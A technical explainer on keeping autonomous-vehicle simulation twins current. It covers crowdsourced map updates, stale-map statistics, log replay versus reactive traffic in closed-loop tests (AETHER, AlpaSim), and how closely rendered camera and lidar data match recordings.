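Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance cameras, collects compact descriptions of the road instead of images. According to its *REM™ Gives Our Autonomous Vehicles the HD Maps They Need* (2021), customers' cars process the images on board and send about 10 kilobytes per kilometre. The company gives bandwidth and privacy as its reasons. Mobileye's *The Why and How of Making HD Maps for Automated Vehicles* puts the data sent at about 200 megabytes per car per year. Mobileye (2026) reports data from over 8 million vehicles, which covered 34 billion miles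 in the previous year.

Packets this small can correct a lane map, but fitting a scene to logs requires camera images and lidar data. Developers therefore also need full recordings from places where something has happened, and a trigger lets them collect these without uploading everything.

*Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) describes a trigger for updating mapped traffic signs, developed by Renault and the University of Technology of Compiègne. A car uploads its sign detections if they disagree with its map. The server issues a "job request" for that part of the map, and every equipped car that enters the area uploads its detections, whether or not it noticed a change. When the map reaches the required quality, the server sends the new version to all cars and closes the request. A similar trigger could make a car save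 a minute of raw sensor data.

The job request also corrects a bias. If only the cars that had detected a change uploaded data, the server would receive the false alarms but none of the reports that contradicted them. The process still depends on a first alarm, because a change that no car detects triggers no request. If five cars each miss 28% of changes and their errors are independent, all five will miss a given change only about 0.2% of the time. Their errors may not be independent, though, because worn paint in deep shade may cause every car to miss the same change.

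### From many reports to one edit

Reports from several passes can be combined, starting from the odds that a tile has changed, here about 1 to 18,000. With the detector above, each "changed" report multiplies the odds by 0.72/0.26 ≈ 2.8, and each "unchanged" report multiplies them by 0.28/0.74 ≈ 0.38. Thirteen "changed" reports in a row would raise the probability above 95%. But 28% of the reports on a changed tile are wrong, so reaching 95% would take about 28 passes on average. It would take more if the cars share errors.

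Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues reached a similar number for a different task, placing signs on a map. They simulated cars driving along a 1.2-kilometre street with 33 signs. Each car missed about 10% of the signs, misread about 5% and placed signs a few metres from their true positions. The server sorted the reports by sign type, then grouped those close together. The team scored the map with F1, which combines the share of real signs found with the share of mapped signs that exist (1 is perfect). The score rose from about 0.75 with five cars to 0.95 with more than 25, and extra cars added little after about 30. Collecting 30 reports takes an hour on a street where an equipped car passes every two minutes, and a month where one passes each day.

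Different cars also report different positions for the same new line. In Du and colleagues' method, each car estimates the uncertainty of its own measurement, and more precise reports get more weight. Suppose one car places a new stop line 10.0 metres from the kerb corner, give or take 0.2 metres, and another places it at 10.6 metres, give or take 0.6. Weighting each by one over its uncertainty squared gives 10.06 metres, while a plain average would give 10.3. They tested the method on 15 driving clips, six on straight roads and nine on turns. On the straight roads, weighting improved the map's accuracy score from 50.7 to 57.6 out of 100 after three passes.

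If a line has moved, averaging its old and new positions would put it where there was never a line, so Du and colleagues treat the move as one deletion and one addition. *RoadMap* (2021) shows a case from Shanghai in which redrawn lane lines gradually replaced the old ones, so the map contained a mixture of both for a while.

Automated map edits still need human checks. *PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how AutoNavi, Alibaba's Chinese map service, automated three editing tasks: connecting roads inside junctions, finding where lanes merge or split, and marking where cars may drive. Staff used to check every edit and now check 3% to 7%, depending on the task. In samples of about 200 edits a week and 500 a month, 98.4% to 99.8% were correct. If the junction error rate held for all 2.31 million junctions the system covers, about 38,000 would contain a mistake.

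AutoNavi also went from weekly to hourly updates, but the hourly figure doesn't include the wait for enough cars to pass a changed spot. Neither Mobileye nor AutoNavi says how long it takes to correct the map after a street changes. The upload sizes, the update frequency and the claim that Waymo shares changes in real time come from the companies themselves. The detection accuracies are easier to check, because Lambert and Hays published their data and code.

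### Two copies of the stop line

A twin fitted to logs contains the stop line twice, once in the lane map and once in the coloured blobs. If engineers correct only the map, simulated traffic stops at the new line but the camera images still show the old one. To correct the images, a fleet car has to record the junction again and the developer has to refit the scene. There is little research on this second step. *SceneEdited* (2025) notes that most work on updating concerns the lane map and that the layer of 3D points has little support. *Mind the map!* (2023) points out that Lambert and Hays's dataset marks where a map is wrong but does not include the corrected map, so it can't be used to score a method that produces one.

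The developer also has to keep the old versions. Suppose the city moves a stop line on 3 May, a car records a log on 6 May, and the map's owner corrects the map on 10 May. Engineers need the outdated map the car was carrying to reproduce the software's decisions on 6 May, and the new layout to simulate the street. Each edit therefore needs two dates, the day the road changed and the day the map did. Lambert and Hays handle part of this by storing each recording with the map the car used at the time.

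### How much of the map is stale

Even a good update process leaves some of the map wrong at any moment. For example, if each road segment changes once a year and a fleet car checks it once a week without missing any changes, a change goes unnoticed for half a week on average. Each segment is then out of date about 1% of the time (half a week in 52), and a route of 100 segments has about a 62% chance of containing at least one out-of-date segment (1 − 0.9904¹⁰⁰). If each check caught only 72% of changes, that chance would rise to about 82%.

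Tiles of city street permanently change far less often than the assumed once a year. Over five months, Lambert and Hays found new lane markings or crosswalks in 0.07% of tiles in Palo Alto and 0.68% in Pittsburgh. Pittsburgh's rate comes to about 1.6% a year, a sixtieth of the assumed rate. At that rate, with perfect weekly checks, a 3-kilometre route of 100 tiles would have less than a 2% chance of containing a stale one. But a robotaxi that drives 200 kilometres a day would meet a changed tile about every three days if one tile in 18,000 had changed.

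One out-of-date tile can reverse a test result. Suppose the city moves the cycle crossing at the example junction 3 metres closer to the approaching car. The twin with the old layout still shows the car stopping 3 metres short of the cyclist, but on the real street it would now stop at the edge of the cyclist's path. The old layout is still useful for finding bugs, since some other junction probably looks like it, but it no longer supports a claim about this junction.

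Temporary changes are much more common in cities than permanent ones, but Lambert and Hays left them out, arguing that the car's perception system should handle cones and barriers, not the map. A 2026 recall shows the risk of depending on perception alone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six cases in April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributes the errors to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction, or both.

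Waymo's recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The remedy improved the software's recognition of construction zones and changed the company's operations to better identify planned zones in advance. A process that waits for 30 cars to report cannot detect a closure that lasts one night. For planned work, the road agency's schedule can provide the information before any car arrives, and engineers can use it to add the cones to a twin.

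### Habits, sensors and software

Detecting a change in how people drive takes data from many drives. Mobileye collects typical driving paths and average comfortable speeds along with the road layout, and a developer can similarly refit its simulated traffic to recent logs. Using only recent logs gives a noisy estimate, but adding older ones hides the change. For example, if an average of 20 of the 10,000 cyclists who pass a junction each month ride through a red light, chance alone would make the monthly count vary between about 11 and 29. If the average rose to 28, it could take several months to distinguish the rise from chance.

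Outdated road-user behaviour in a twin can make a test too easy. If the cyclists in old logs ride at 4 metres per second, a cyclist who appears 8 metres from the car's path takes 2 seconds to reach it. On an electric bike at 6 metres per second, the same cyclist takes 1.3 seconds. A twin that still uses the old speed gives the software more time to react than it would have on the street.

The fleet's sensors change too. When a new vehicle model carries a camera in a different place, the twin must produce images from the new position using logs recorded from the old one. Sensors also shift in their mountings and lose calibration. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues model this as a constant error in each car's measurements, so repeated drives by the same car don't remove it. Combining reports from different cars averages it out, unless all the cars share the fault.

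A software update can change how a whole fleet drives within weeks. Waymo began installing the construction-zone remedy on 16 June 2026, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driving without a human had it. Waymo (2023) also says its software learns from events across the entire fleet, so an encounter in one city can alter how its cars drive in another. The remedy makes cars slow down when they detect possible construction, and drivers behind them must react. Logs from before June contain no such reactions. Developers can still use those logs to rebuild the street, because kerbs and buildings don't depend on the software. To model traffic that reacts to the car, they need logs recorded with the new release or an older one that drove in much the same way.

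## How a recorded event becomes an interactive test

When a cyclist rides through a red light, the log records a few seconds of images, lidar data and positions. To turn this recording into a test, engineers choose a starting point, hand control to the new release of the driving software partway through, and decide how every other road user will move from then on. If they choose those movements poorly, even a good release can crash the simulated car.

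### From log to first run

Fleet logs contain far more uneventful driving than near misses, so engineers search them using measures, commonly time to collision, which is the time until two road users would touch if neither changed speed or direction. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used it together with the number and distance of nearby vehicles to find interactions in a public dataset of more than 1,000 hours of driving. At the example junction, the car was 24 metres from the cyclist's path and travelling at 12 metres per second, so it would have reached it in 2 seconds.

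After rebuilding the scene, the simulator replays the log up to a chosen moment and then hands control to the new software release. The software needs this replay because it plans from the recent past as well as the current image. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) describes a driving model that needs two camera frames taken a second apart. Each test starts with a replayed stretch, called the hand-over, after which the model drives for 5 seconds and makes a new plan every half second.

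The timing of the hand-over affects what the test measures. If the new release takes over just as the cyclist appears, the test covers its braking but not its approach speed. If it takes over ten seconds earlier and drives 1 metre per second slower than the old release did, the car is 10 metres farther back when the cyclist appears. It is still 34 metres away, and the near miss no longer happens. Slowing down may have been right, but the run no longer tests whether the release can brake in time. With a hand-over three seconds before the cyclist appears, the same difference in speed would shift the car by only 3 metres.

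After the hand-over, the simulator and the software take turns. In AETHER (Li et al.), the other road users respond to the car's position at the start of each step, so they can't react to a plan before the car carries it out.

### Scoring the outcome

An episode that ends without a crash can still have been dangerous, so benchmarks combine several checks. Li and colleagues use a score from *NAVSIM*, an earlier benchmark:

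score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12

- N is 0 after a collision that was the ego vehicle's fault, 0.5 after hitting a static object, and otherwise 1.
- D is 0 if a corner of the car leaves the drivable area by more than 0.3 metres, and otherwise 1.
- T is 0 if the time to collision falls below 0.9 seconds, and otherwise 1.
- C is 1 if the ride stays within set comfort limits.
- P is the distance covered, relative to the recorded drive.

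If the frightened cyclist stops in the car's path, the old release needs 1.0 seconds to reach full braking and stops 3 metres short of the cyclist. Its time to collision drops to 0.87 seconds, so T is 0. The new release needs 0.7 seconds and stops 6.6 metres short. Its time to collision never drops below 1.28 seconds, so T is 1. If both brake too hard for the comfort check and the run began 36 metres before the cyclist appeared, the old release scores 5/12 ≈ 0.42. The new one covers 94% of the recorded distance and scores about 0.81.

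The score distinguishes between two releases that both missed the cyclist. However, its weights are a design choice, and a score of 0.81 can't be converted into a crash rate.

### Varying speed, timing and weather

Each run tests a release under one set of conditions, so engineers vary the conditions to find where the release begins to fail. With the cyclist appearing 24 metres ahead on a dry road, the old release can stop in time from speeds up to 13.2 metres per second (47 km/h), and the new one from speeds up to 14.8 metres per second (53 km/h). Both pass at the recorded 43 km/h, but only the new release passes at 50 km/h.

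Timing works the same way. At 12 metres per second, the old release needs 21 metres to stop, so it hits a cyclist who blocks its path less than 1.75 seconds ahead. The new release needs 17.4 metres, which lowers that threshold to 1.45 seconds.

Li and colleagues ran such a test on four driving models. They made a pedestrian or cyclist enter the car's lane at nine timings, when the car was between 0.5 and 6 seconds away. They placed each crossing on the path that the model had driven without one, so that the model would meet it, and used only scenes that the model had driven safely. Three models collided only at the two shortest timings. The fourth, VAD, still hit half of those who entered 2 seconds ahead and some who entered up to 4 seconds ahead. The test used only two to four scenes per model, so it is better evidence of a weakness in VAD than of the others' safety.

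Weather is harder to vary in a scene fitted to logs, and AETHER does not model it. In a hand-built twin, engineers who switch on rain must also lower the tyre grip separately.

Combining ten speeds, nine timings and four kinds of weather would turn one near miss into 360 tests. Some of those combinations may almost never occur, so the share of tests a release passes is not its chance of avoiding a crash.

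### When recorded cars hit the ego vehicle

All of this assumes that the other road users behave sensibly. In log replay they repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does.

Suppose another car was following the ego vehicle at the junction and stopped 2 metres behind it. The new release brakes sooner and stops 3.6 metres farther back. The replayed car still drives to its recorded stopping place and runs 1.6 metres into the back of the ego vehicle, so the better release crashes in the replay where the old one did not.

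Zhang and colleagues measured how badly replay can fail when the ego vehicle departs from the log. They used a driving model to generate alternative paths for it, such as turning another way, changing lane or slowing down. They kept the 2,636 paths that were physically possible and brought it into conflict with other vehicles. When the other vehicles replayed the log, the ego vehicle collided with at least one of them in 83% of the scenes. The rate would be much lower in an ordinary test, because the team chose scenes with conflicts.

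Replay has an advantage when the ego vehicle stays close to the recorded drive. If it does exactly what the recorded car did, the recorded traffic is the most realistic response possible. *NAVSIM* (2024) relies on this by keeping the simulation short. The driving software commits to a plan for a few seconds, and the benchmark assumes that the plan does not affect other road users.

Benchmarks also try to filter out false crashes by assigning fault. Li and colleagues blame the ego vehicle for a collision unless it was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Under this rule, the new release is not at fault at the junction, but a car that stopped for no reason on a fast road would also not be at fault, even though it endangers the people behind it.

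### Traffic that can brake

The alternative is reactive traffic, and its simplest form is a formula for how a driver follows the car in front. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the intelligent driver model in 2000, in a study of congested traffic. It gives the follower's acceleration *a* as

a = a_max [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/g)² ]

s* = s₀ + max( 0, vT + vΔv / (2√(a_max b)) )

Here v is the follower's speed, v₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road, g the gap to the car ahead, and Δv how much faster the follower is than that car. The desired gap s* is a minimum distance s₀, plus the distance the follower covers in T seconds, plus an extra distance when it is closing in on the car ahead. AETHER sets s₀ to 2.5 metres, T to 1.2 seconds, the maximum acceleration a_max to 2 m/s² and the comfortable braking rate b to 3 m/s².

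Suppose the follower is 22 metres behind the ego vehicle, both are travelling at 12 metres per second, and v₀ = 15. The desired gap is 2.5 + 14.4 = 16.9 metres, and a = 2 × (1 − 0.41 − 0.59) = 0, so the follower keeps its speed.

The ego vehicle now brakes for the cyclist at 8 metres per second squared. One second later it is down to 4 metres per second. The follower has slowed to 10.7 and the gap has shrunk to 18.5 metres. The desired gap has grown to 2.5 + 12.8 + 14.5 = 29.8 metres because the follower is closing in at 6.7 metres per second. Its acceleration is

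a = 2 × (1 − 0.26 − 2.58) ≈ −3.7 metres per second squared.

When the calculation is repeated every quarter of a second, the follower's braking peaks at 5.2 just as the ego vehicle stops, and the follower comes to rest about 2.5 metres behind it. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier, the follower does too.

A human driver might not stop in time. Someone who reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 32.4 metres to stop. Only 31 metres are available, so the car hits the ego vehicle at nearly 4 metres per second. The formula doesn't model reaction delay or distraction, so while reactive traffic removes the false crashes of log replay, it may also remove some crashes that would happen on a real road.

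### What changed when AETHER's traffic reacted

Li and colleagues ran the same tests with both kinds of traffic, using four end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path: UniAD, VAD, a camera-only version of TransFuser, and GaussianFusion. Each model drove 55 street scenes that they had not used to train their image-correction software. It drove each scene three times for up to 12 seconds, once from the recorded starting state and twice from slightly altered ones. Four runs failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs of episodes that differed only in the traffic.

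In the reactive version, each recorded vehicle followed its logged path and speed until the ego vehicle or another vehicle blocked it. It then braked according to the intelligent driver model and afterwards caught up with its logged schedule. AETHER also added vehicles where traffic near the ego vehicle thinned out.

| Model | Paired episodes | Ego at fault: replay | Ego at fault: reactive | Not at fault: replay | Not at fault: reactive |
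|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 161 | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 165 | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 165 | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 165 | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 656 | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault fell from 195 to 9. Under replay, 98% of them were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the ego vehicle (above 4 metres per second squared), so the models rarely caused these crashes by stopping suddenly. In a typical case, UniAD drove more slowly than the recorded car had, and the replayed car behind kept its recorded speed and ran into it.

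The number of at-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, an increase of 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10, and Li and colleagues call the change not significant. They nevertheless claim in the abstract that replay leads to "under-counting collisions caused by the ego itself". The count rose for all four models, which supports this claim but does not establish it. If the rise is real, it could have two causes: a replayed rear-end crash can end an episode before the model makes its own mistake, and the vehicles that AETHER adds give the model more to hit.

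The four models ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although the differences between adjacent models were too small to be reliable. So replay may be adequate for choosing between models as different as these, even if its collision rate is badly wrong. Li and colleagues state that they have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. Their results show that replay produces false crashes, but not how many crashes real drivers would have had.

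### How assumed reactions go wrong

Li and colleagues also found that test results depend heavily on the choice of traffic. When they replaced the traffic with three vehicles that used only the intelligent driver model, the outcome switched between collision and no collision in 52% of UniAD's episodes and 45% of TransFuser's, compared with 5% to 6% when they repeated the simulation unchanged. The replacement altered both the number of vehicles and their behaviour, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

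In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) compared two reactive models by replacing the intelligent driver model with SMART. They point out that the intelligent driver model considers only the vehicle ahead in its own lane, so a simulated driver ignores a car that is signalling and edging over from the next lane, then brakes too hard once it has merged. SMART is a neural network that learned from recorded traffic to predict how road users move next. The team tested 14 ways of driving the ego vehicle in 1,090 scenarios of 15 seconds each.

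Thirteen of the 14 planners scored 2 to 8 points lower out of 100 with SMART than with the intelligent driver model, and the other's score did not change. However, some planners did better with SMART in lane changes and other scenes with several lanes, because SMART's drivers made room for them. The intelligent driver model made the planners look better overall but worse at interacting with other traffic.

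One of the 14 entries was the recorded human drive. It scored 94 when the surrounding traffic replayed the log, 80 when the intelligent driver model controlled the traffic, and 76 when SMART did. The human had driven safely among the real vehicles, but the recorded path cannot adapt when simulated vehicles behave differently. Part of any low score in reactive traffic may therefore be due to the simulated vehicles' behavior.

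Over 8 seconds, SMART's vehicles were on average 0.75 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 9.6 metres for the older intelligent driver model. Zhang and colleagues explain why such figures don't prove that the simulated vehicles react correctly. The most popular realism benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, lets the traffic model control the ego vehicle as well as the other vehicles. The model can then coordinate both sides of an encounter, which it cannot do when separate software drives the ego vehicle. Hagedorn and colleagues chose SMART partly because of its good results in that challenge.

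Simulated traffic of this kind suits ordinary driving, but it leaves out the rare behaviour that a safety test most needs. Hagedorn and colleagues always use SMART's most probable next movement so that a test gives the same result every time, which excludes less likely movements. Li and colleagues fitted their pedestrian model to 1,138 recorded road entries. No pedestrian in those recordings stepped out when a vehicle was less than 2 seconds away, so their simulated pedestrians never do so unless the vehicle is yielding. AETHER uses assumed values for its cyclists because the recordings contained too few cyclist decisions, and in one published episode a cyclist stops for the car. To keep the recorded near miss in the test, engineers have to script the cyclist's red-light violation and let only the surrounding traffic react.

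### What the 2026 AlpaSim challenge uses

The largest public competition of this kind still replays the log. NVIDIA opened it in June 2026 with the research lab KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong. It uses AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source closed-loop simulator, which launched with about 900 reconstructed 20-second scenes. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) describes two tracks, one built on NVIDIA's own driving data from nine countries and one on nuPlan, the dataset that Zhang and Hagedorn also used. Entries closed on 31 October and 16 November.

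KE:SAI also helped run the earlier NAVSIM contests. It explains in *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) that NAVSIM ignored the limits of a car's computer and that entrants were adding complexity for marginal gains. AlpaSim sets a memory limit and runs in closed loop.

According to *Lao Siji*, the third-placed entry on the NVIDIA-data track, the other road users on that track repeat their logged movements. Shu and colleagues, who won the nuPlan track, report the same for theirs. Their software kept the car still if it was stationary at the hand-over, and in 76 scenes a replayed vehicle drove into the back of it. Letting the car creep forward by up to 3.5 metres on a clear road cut this to 39 scenes.

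A run scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than 4 metres sideways from the recorded path. Otherwise, the score is the distance it covers as a share of the human driver's distance, with full marks at 80% or more. Being hit from behind carries no direct penalty, but a cautious car can lose points for covering too little distance.

Replay can also affect how developers train their software. *Lao Siji* reports no measurable gain from teaching its model to stop and wait exactly where the human had, because the scoring does not penalize running a red light and a car that sets off late can be hit by the replayed car behind it. In 31 of the 35 at-fault front collisions where the human's timing was known, the model's car was ahead of the human driver, typically by 2 seconds. Some of those crashes may be false too, since a real driver on the cross street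 might have slowed down.

NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announces a learned traffic model for the same simulator, with vehicles that respond to the ego vehicle.

### Events that no fleet has recorded

Engineers can vary a near miss only if the logs contain something like it. For other events, some developers use world models, AI systems that learn from video and other sensor data to predict how a scene will develop. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* reports that the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, can simulate tornadoes and wandering elephants. Waymo says such "what if" scenes help it improve its software faster and expand to more cities safely.

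Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon told Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. He also objects to designing robotaxis with synthetic data, asking where the ground truth is when "you have AI talking to AI."

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, says that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models is "the ultimate in hubris" and will lead to deaths. She says only testing can show that a world model is good enough, and that companies are not doing enough of it.

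The elephant shows how such an error could stay hidden. Suppose the world model always makes elephants walk slowly in a straight line. Software trained on those scenes learns to pass close to them. It then passes a test in scenes from the same model because the training and the test share the mistake, but a real elephant that turned round would expose it.

Waymo answered by citing its low rate of serious crashes on real roads and saying that its internal benchmarks show the highest level of realism to date. The miles driven on real roads provide no way to check the simulated elephant, and outsiders cannot examine the internal benchmarks.

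Waabi defended its simulator with a realism score from paired tests on real and simulated roads. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, said developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. Paired tests can show this realism for events that a team can stage on a track, such as a dummy cyclist crossing. A generated tornado can help find bugs, but passing a test in one is weak evidence of safety because nobody can stage a real tornado to compare it with.

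## How closely simulated sensor data match recordings

Each frame of a driving log includes a real photograph. Researchers can render the same moment from the same position in a twin and measure how far the two images differ, without a test track or a second drive. Li and colleagues used this method to check the simulated sensors of AETHER, the Gaussian-splatting environment whose traffic experiment the previous section described. They took 510 moments from 17 scenes of nuScenes, a public set of driving logs from Boston and Singapore, and rendered the view from all six cameras for each. They then rendered the moments again with the car one, two and three metres to the side of its recorded path.

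### Three ways to score a rendering

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. A pretrained image-recognition network turns each image into a list of numbers describing its content. FID compares the average μ and the spread Σ of those lists for the real set (r) and the rendered set (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the network produced only one number per image, with mean 5 and standard deviation 2 for the real images and mean 8 and standard deviation 1 for the rendered ones, FID would be (5 − 8)² + (2 − 1)² = 10. An FID of zero means that the network's outputs for the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

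FID compares whole sets of images rather than matched pairs, so a twin that rendered all 3,060 images perfectly but in the wrong order would still get the best possible score, zero. Deleting the cyclist from one image would hardly change the score. *HanoiWorld* (2026), a paper on a world model for driving, warns that FID may not account for physical plausibility or relevance to planning.

Mean average precision (mAP) scores a detector's output. Its simplest form ranks the detections by confidence, computes the precision at each correct one (the share of detections so far that are correct), and averages these values over all the real objects. Suppose the scene contains a van and a cyclist, and the detector's ranked list is the van, a phantom car, then the cyclist. Precision is 1 at the van and 2/3 at the cyclist, so the average is 0.83. If the twin renders the cyclist so dull that the detector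 misses it, the cyclist counts as zero and the average falls to 0.5. Li and colleagues average over two classes (vehicles, which include bicycles, and pedestrians) and over four limits, from 0.5 to 4 metres, on how far a detection may lie from the object's true centre.

Average displacement error (ADE) scores the planned path. The software plans N future positions, usually half a second apart, once from the real images (p) and once from the rendered ones (p̂):

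ADE = (1/N) Σ_k ‖p̂_k − p_k‖

If the two plans drift apart by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6 metres over six positions, the ADE is 0.35 metres.

Only mAP and ADE relate directly to driving, because both are computed from the output of the software under test. FID is computed without that software, so it can improve or worsen even if the car drives the same way.

### What a detector loses on rendered images

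Li and colleagues compared AETHER with several other renderers, three of which are in the table: the open-source simulator HUGSIM and the methods Street Gaussians and OmniRe. AETHER uses OmniRe's reconstruction and adds a network that repairs the images.

| Images | FID, recorded position | UniAD mAP, recorded position | UniAD mAP, 3 m to the side | VAD mAP, recorded position | VAD mAP, 3 m to the side | UniAD plan ADE |
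|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real camera | – | 0.380 | – | 0.202 | – | – |
| HUGSIM | 37.4 | 0.241 | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.068 | 0.52 m |
| Street Gaussians | 42.2 | 0.253 | 0.215 | 0.107 | 0.080 | 0.46 m |
| OmniRe | 47.2 | 0.263 | 0.235 | 0.107 | 0.081 | 0.56 m |
| AETHER | 16.9 | 0.265 | 0.242 | 0.170 | 0.149 | 0.41 m |

UniAD's score falls 30%, from 0.380 on real images to 0.265 on AETHER's simulated images, with the car at its logged position. Moving the car three metres sideways lowers the score by another 0.023, so about five sixths of the total loss is present before the car leaves its logged path. For VAD, the share is about 60%.

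The loss is much larger for pedestrians than for vehicles. On AETHER's images from the recorded position, UniAD's score drops from 0.415 to 0.392 for vehicles and from 0.345 to 0.137 for pedestrians, so a crash with a simulated pedestrian may well be a false alarm. The loss also varies between streets. On 20 of the scenes that Li and colleagues used for closed-loop tests, UniAD's score drops from 0.415 to 0.221, a loss of 47%.

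How closely simulated images match real ones also depends on the detector, so no single fidelity score for a twin holds for every detector a developer might run in it. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors on views rendered by the neural field NeuRAD, using dry daytime scenes and images withheld from the fitting. Compared with real images, BEVFormer lost 24% of its mAP, PETR 48% and FCOS3D 58%. They also measured whether each detector makes the same mistakes on both kinds of image. They treated the detections on real images as the truth for the rendered ones, then the reverse, and averaged the two scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, BEVFormer's agreement was 77 and FCOS3D's was 46.

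When Lindström and colleagues retrained FCOS3D with some rendered images in its training data, its performance loss on rendered images shrank from 58% to 27%, but its mAP on real images fell from 32.2 to 31.2 (on a 100-point scale). The developer must then also put the retrained detector in the cars, because otherwise the twin would be testing software that the cars don't run.

Lindström and colleagues also give the best argument for keeping FID. Of four image measures, FID and LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, tracked BEVFormer's agreement most closely across scenes. But when AETHER's image repair cut FID from 47.2 to 16.9, UniAD's mAP rose only from 0.263 to 0.265, while VAD's rose from 0.107 to 0.170. FID can probably help identify scenes that a given renderer handles badly, but a better FID is a poor guide to how much a particular detector will improve.

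### Repairing views from beside the recorded path

AETHER's repair network, the restorer, cannot train on photographs of views from beside the path, because no camera recorded them. Li and colleagues instead trained it on 2,400 pairs of images, each with a rendering from an incompletely fitted reconstruction and a real photograph of the same view. The blur and holes in these renderings resemble the damage in off-route views. The pairs came from scenes excluded from the evaluations.

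The restorer changes only the camera images, and the lidar data still come from the original blobs. It could therefore shift or paint over a cyclist who remains in the lidar data. Li and colleagues checked for this by measuring how far image content moved between the raw and the repaired rendering. Inside the outlines of road users the median shift was 0.05 pixels, so the two sensors stay aligned. Because the check compares only the two renderings, it doesn't show whether the new detail matches the real street.

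To decide how far the car may stray before its images stop being usable, the team defines the detection retained at a sideways offset δ:

ρ(δ) = (detector's average precision at offset δ) / (its average precision at offset 0)

The trust radius δ* is the largest offset up to which ρ stays at or above 0.9. VAD scores 0.170 on the path, 0.163 at two metres and 0.149 at three, so ρ is 0.96 at two metres and 0.88 at three. Its trust radius is therefore two metres, while UniAD's is three. A simulation step counts as trusted if the car is within the radius and its heading is within 10° of the logged heading.

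The denominator of ρ comes from rendered images, so the radius leaves out any performance the detector lost to rendering on the recorded path. If the denominator came from real images, ρ would start at 0.265/0.380 = 0.70 for UniAD and 0.170/0.202 = 0.84 for VAD. Both are under 0.9 before the car leaves the recorded path, so no step would count as trusted. Li and colleagues report the on-path loss separately and state that the flag does not certify real-world fidelity.

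In the closed-loop runs, 78% of steps were trusted. With reactive traffic, 64% of the ego vehicle's at-fault collisions happened in trusted steps, and the team attributes those collisions to the driving model. This share depends on the heading limit, because heading disqualified far more steps than sideways offset did. Tightening the limit from 10° to 5° lowers the trusted share of VAD's at-fault collisions from 51% to 35%.

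Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a much stricter limit in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, accepting renderings from HUGSIM only within about 0.6 metres of the path, based on FID and a related image measure.

A detector may also score badly on an off-route view because the view is unfamiliar, even if the rendering is good. Lindström and colleagues moved a simulated car two metres left, so that it straddled the road edge, a position that is rare in the training data. A mapping model still placed the car inside the road. The researchers could not fully separate the effect of the unfamiliar view from that of poor rendering, which would be hard to do without a real photograph from the same spot.

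### Lidar ranges

Li and colleagues tested simulated lidar on another public dataset, PandaSet. They withheld 39 sweeps from each of three recordings, fitted the scenes to the remaining data and compared the simulated ranges with the withheld ones. Their method had a root-mean-square error of 2.85 metres, compared with 3.75 for SplatAD and 7.53 for NeuRAD.

A few very large misses account for the root-mean-square error of 2.85 metres. The median squared error was only 0.0066 square metres, which means that about half the beams were within 8 centimetres. If one beam in a hundred passes the edge of a cyclist and hits a building 28 metres farther back, the root-mean-square error is 2.8 metres even if all the other beams are exact. AETHER was about as accurate as SplatAD at predicting which beams would not return (96.6% against 96.7% correct) and slightly less accurate at predicting signal strength.

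These measures assess geometry and, like FID, do not involve the driving software. UniAD and VAD use only cameras, so their detection scores cannot be used to assess the simulated lidar. GaussianFusion is the only one of the four models in the study that takes lidar. Its plans were among the least faithful, with an ADE of 0.76 metres whether or not the restorer had repaired the images.

### Similar errors in open loop, growing errors in closed loop

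Lin and colleagues ran three end-to-end models in open loop, with the car following the log, on real nuScenes images and on HUGSIM's reconstructions of the same scenes. Each model's error was about the same on both, which the team took as confirmation that the reconstruction is faithful. *DecoupleGS* (2026), which describes an earlier simulator from the Tongji team, reported less favourable results for HUGSIM. UniAD's average error was 0.76 metres on real images, 0.82 on DecoupleGS's renderings, 0.94 on HUGSIM's and 1.15 on those of another simulator, RealEngine. The Tongji team was promoting its own simulator, but together the two studies suggest that the open-loop gap between real and simulated images is modest for a good renderer.

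Plans with equal errors can still differ. If one plan ends up 0.8 metres to the left of where the human drove and the other 0.8 metres to the right, they are 1.6 metres apart. The ADE values in the table measure the distance between the plans, and UniAD's plans on HUGSIM's images were on average 0.52 metres from its plans on the real ones.

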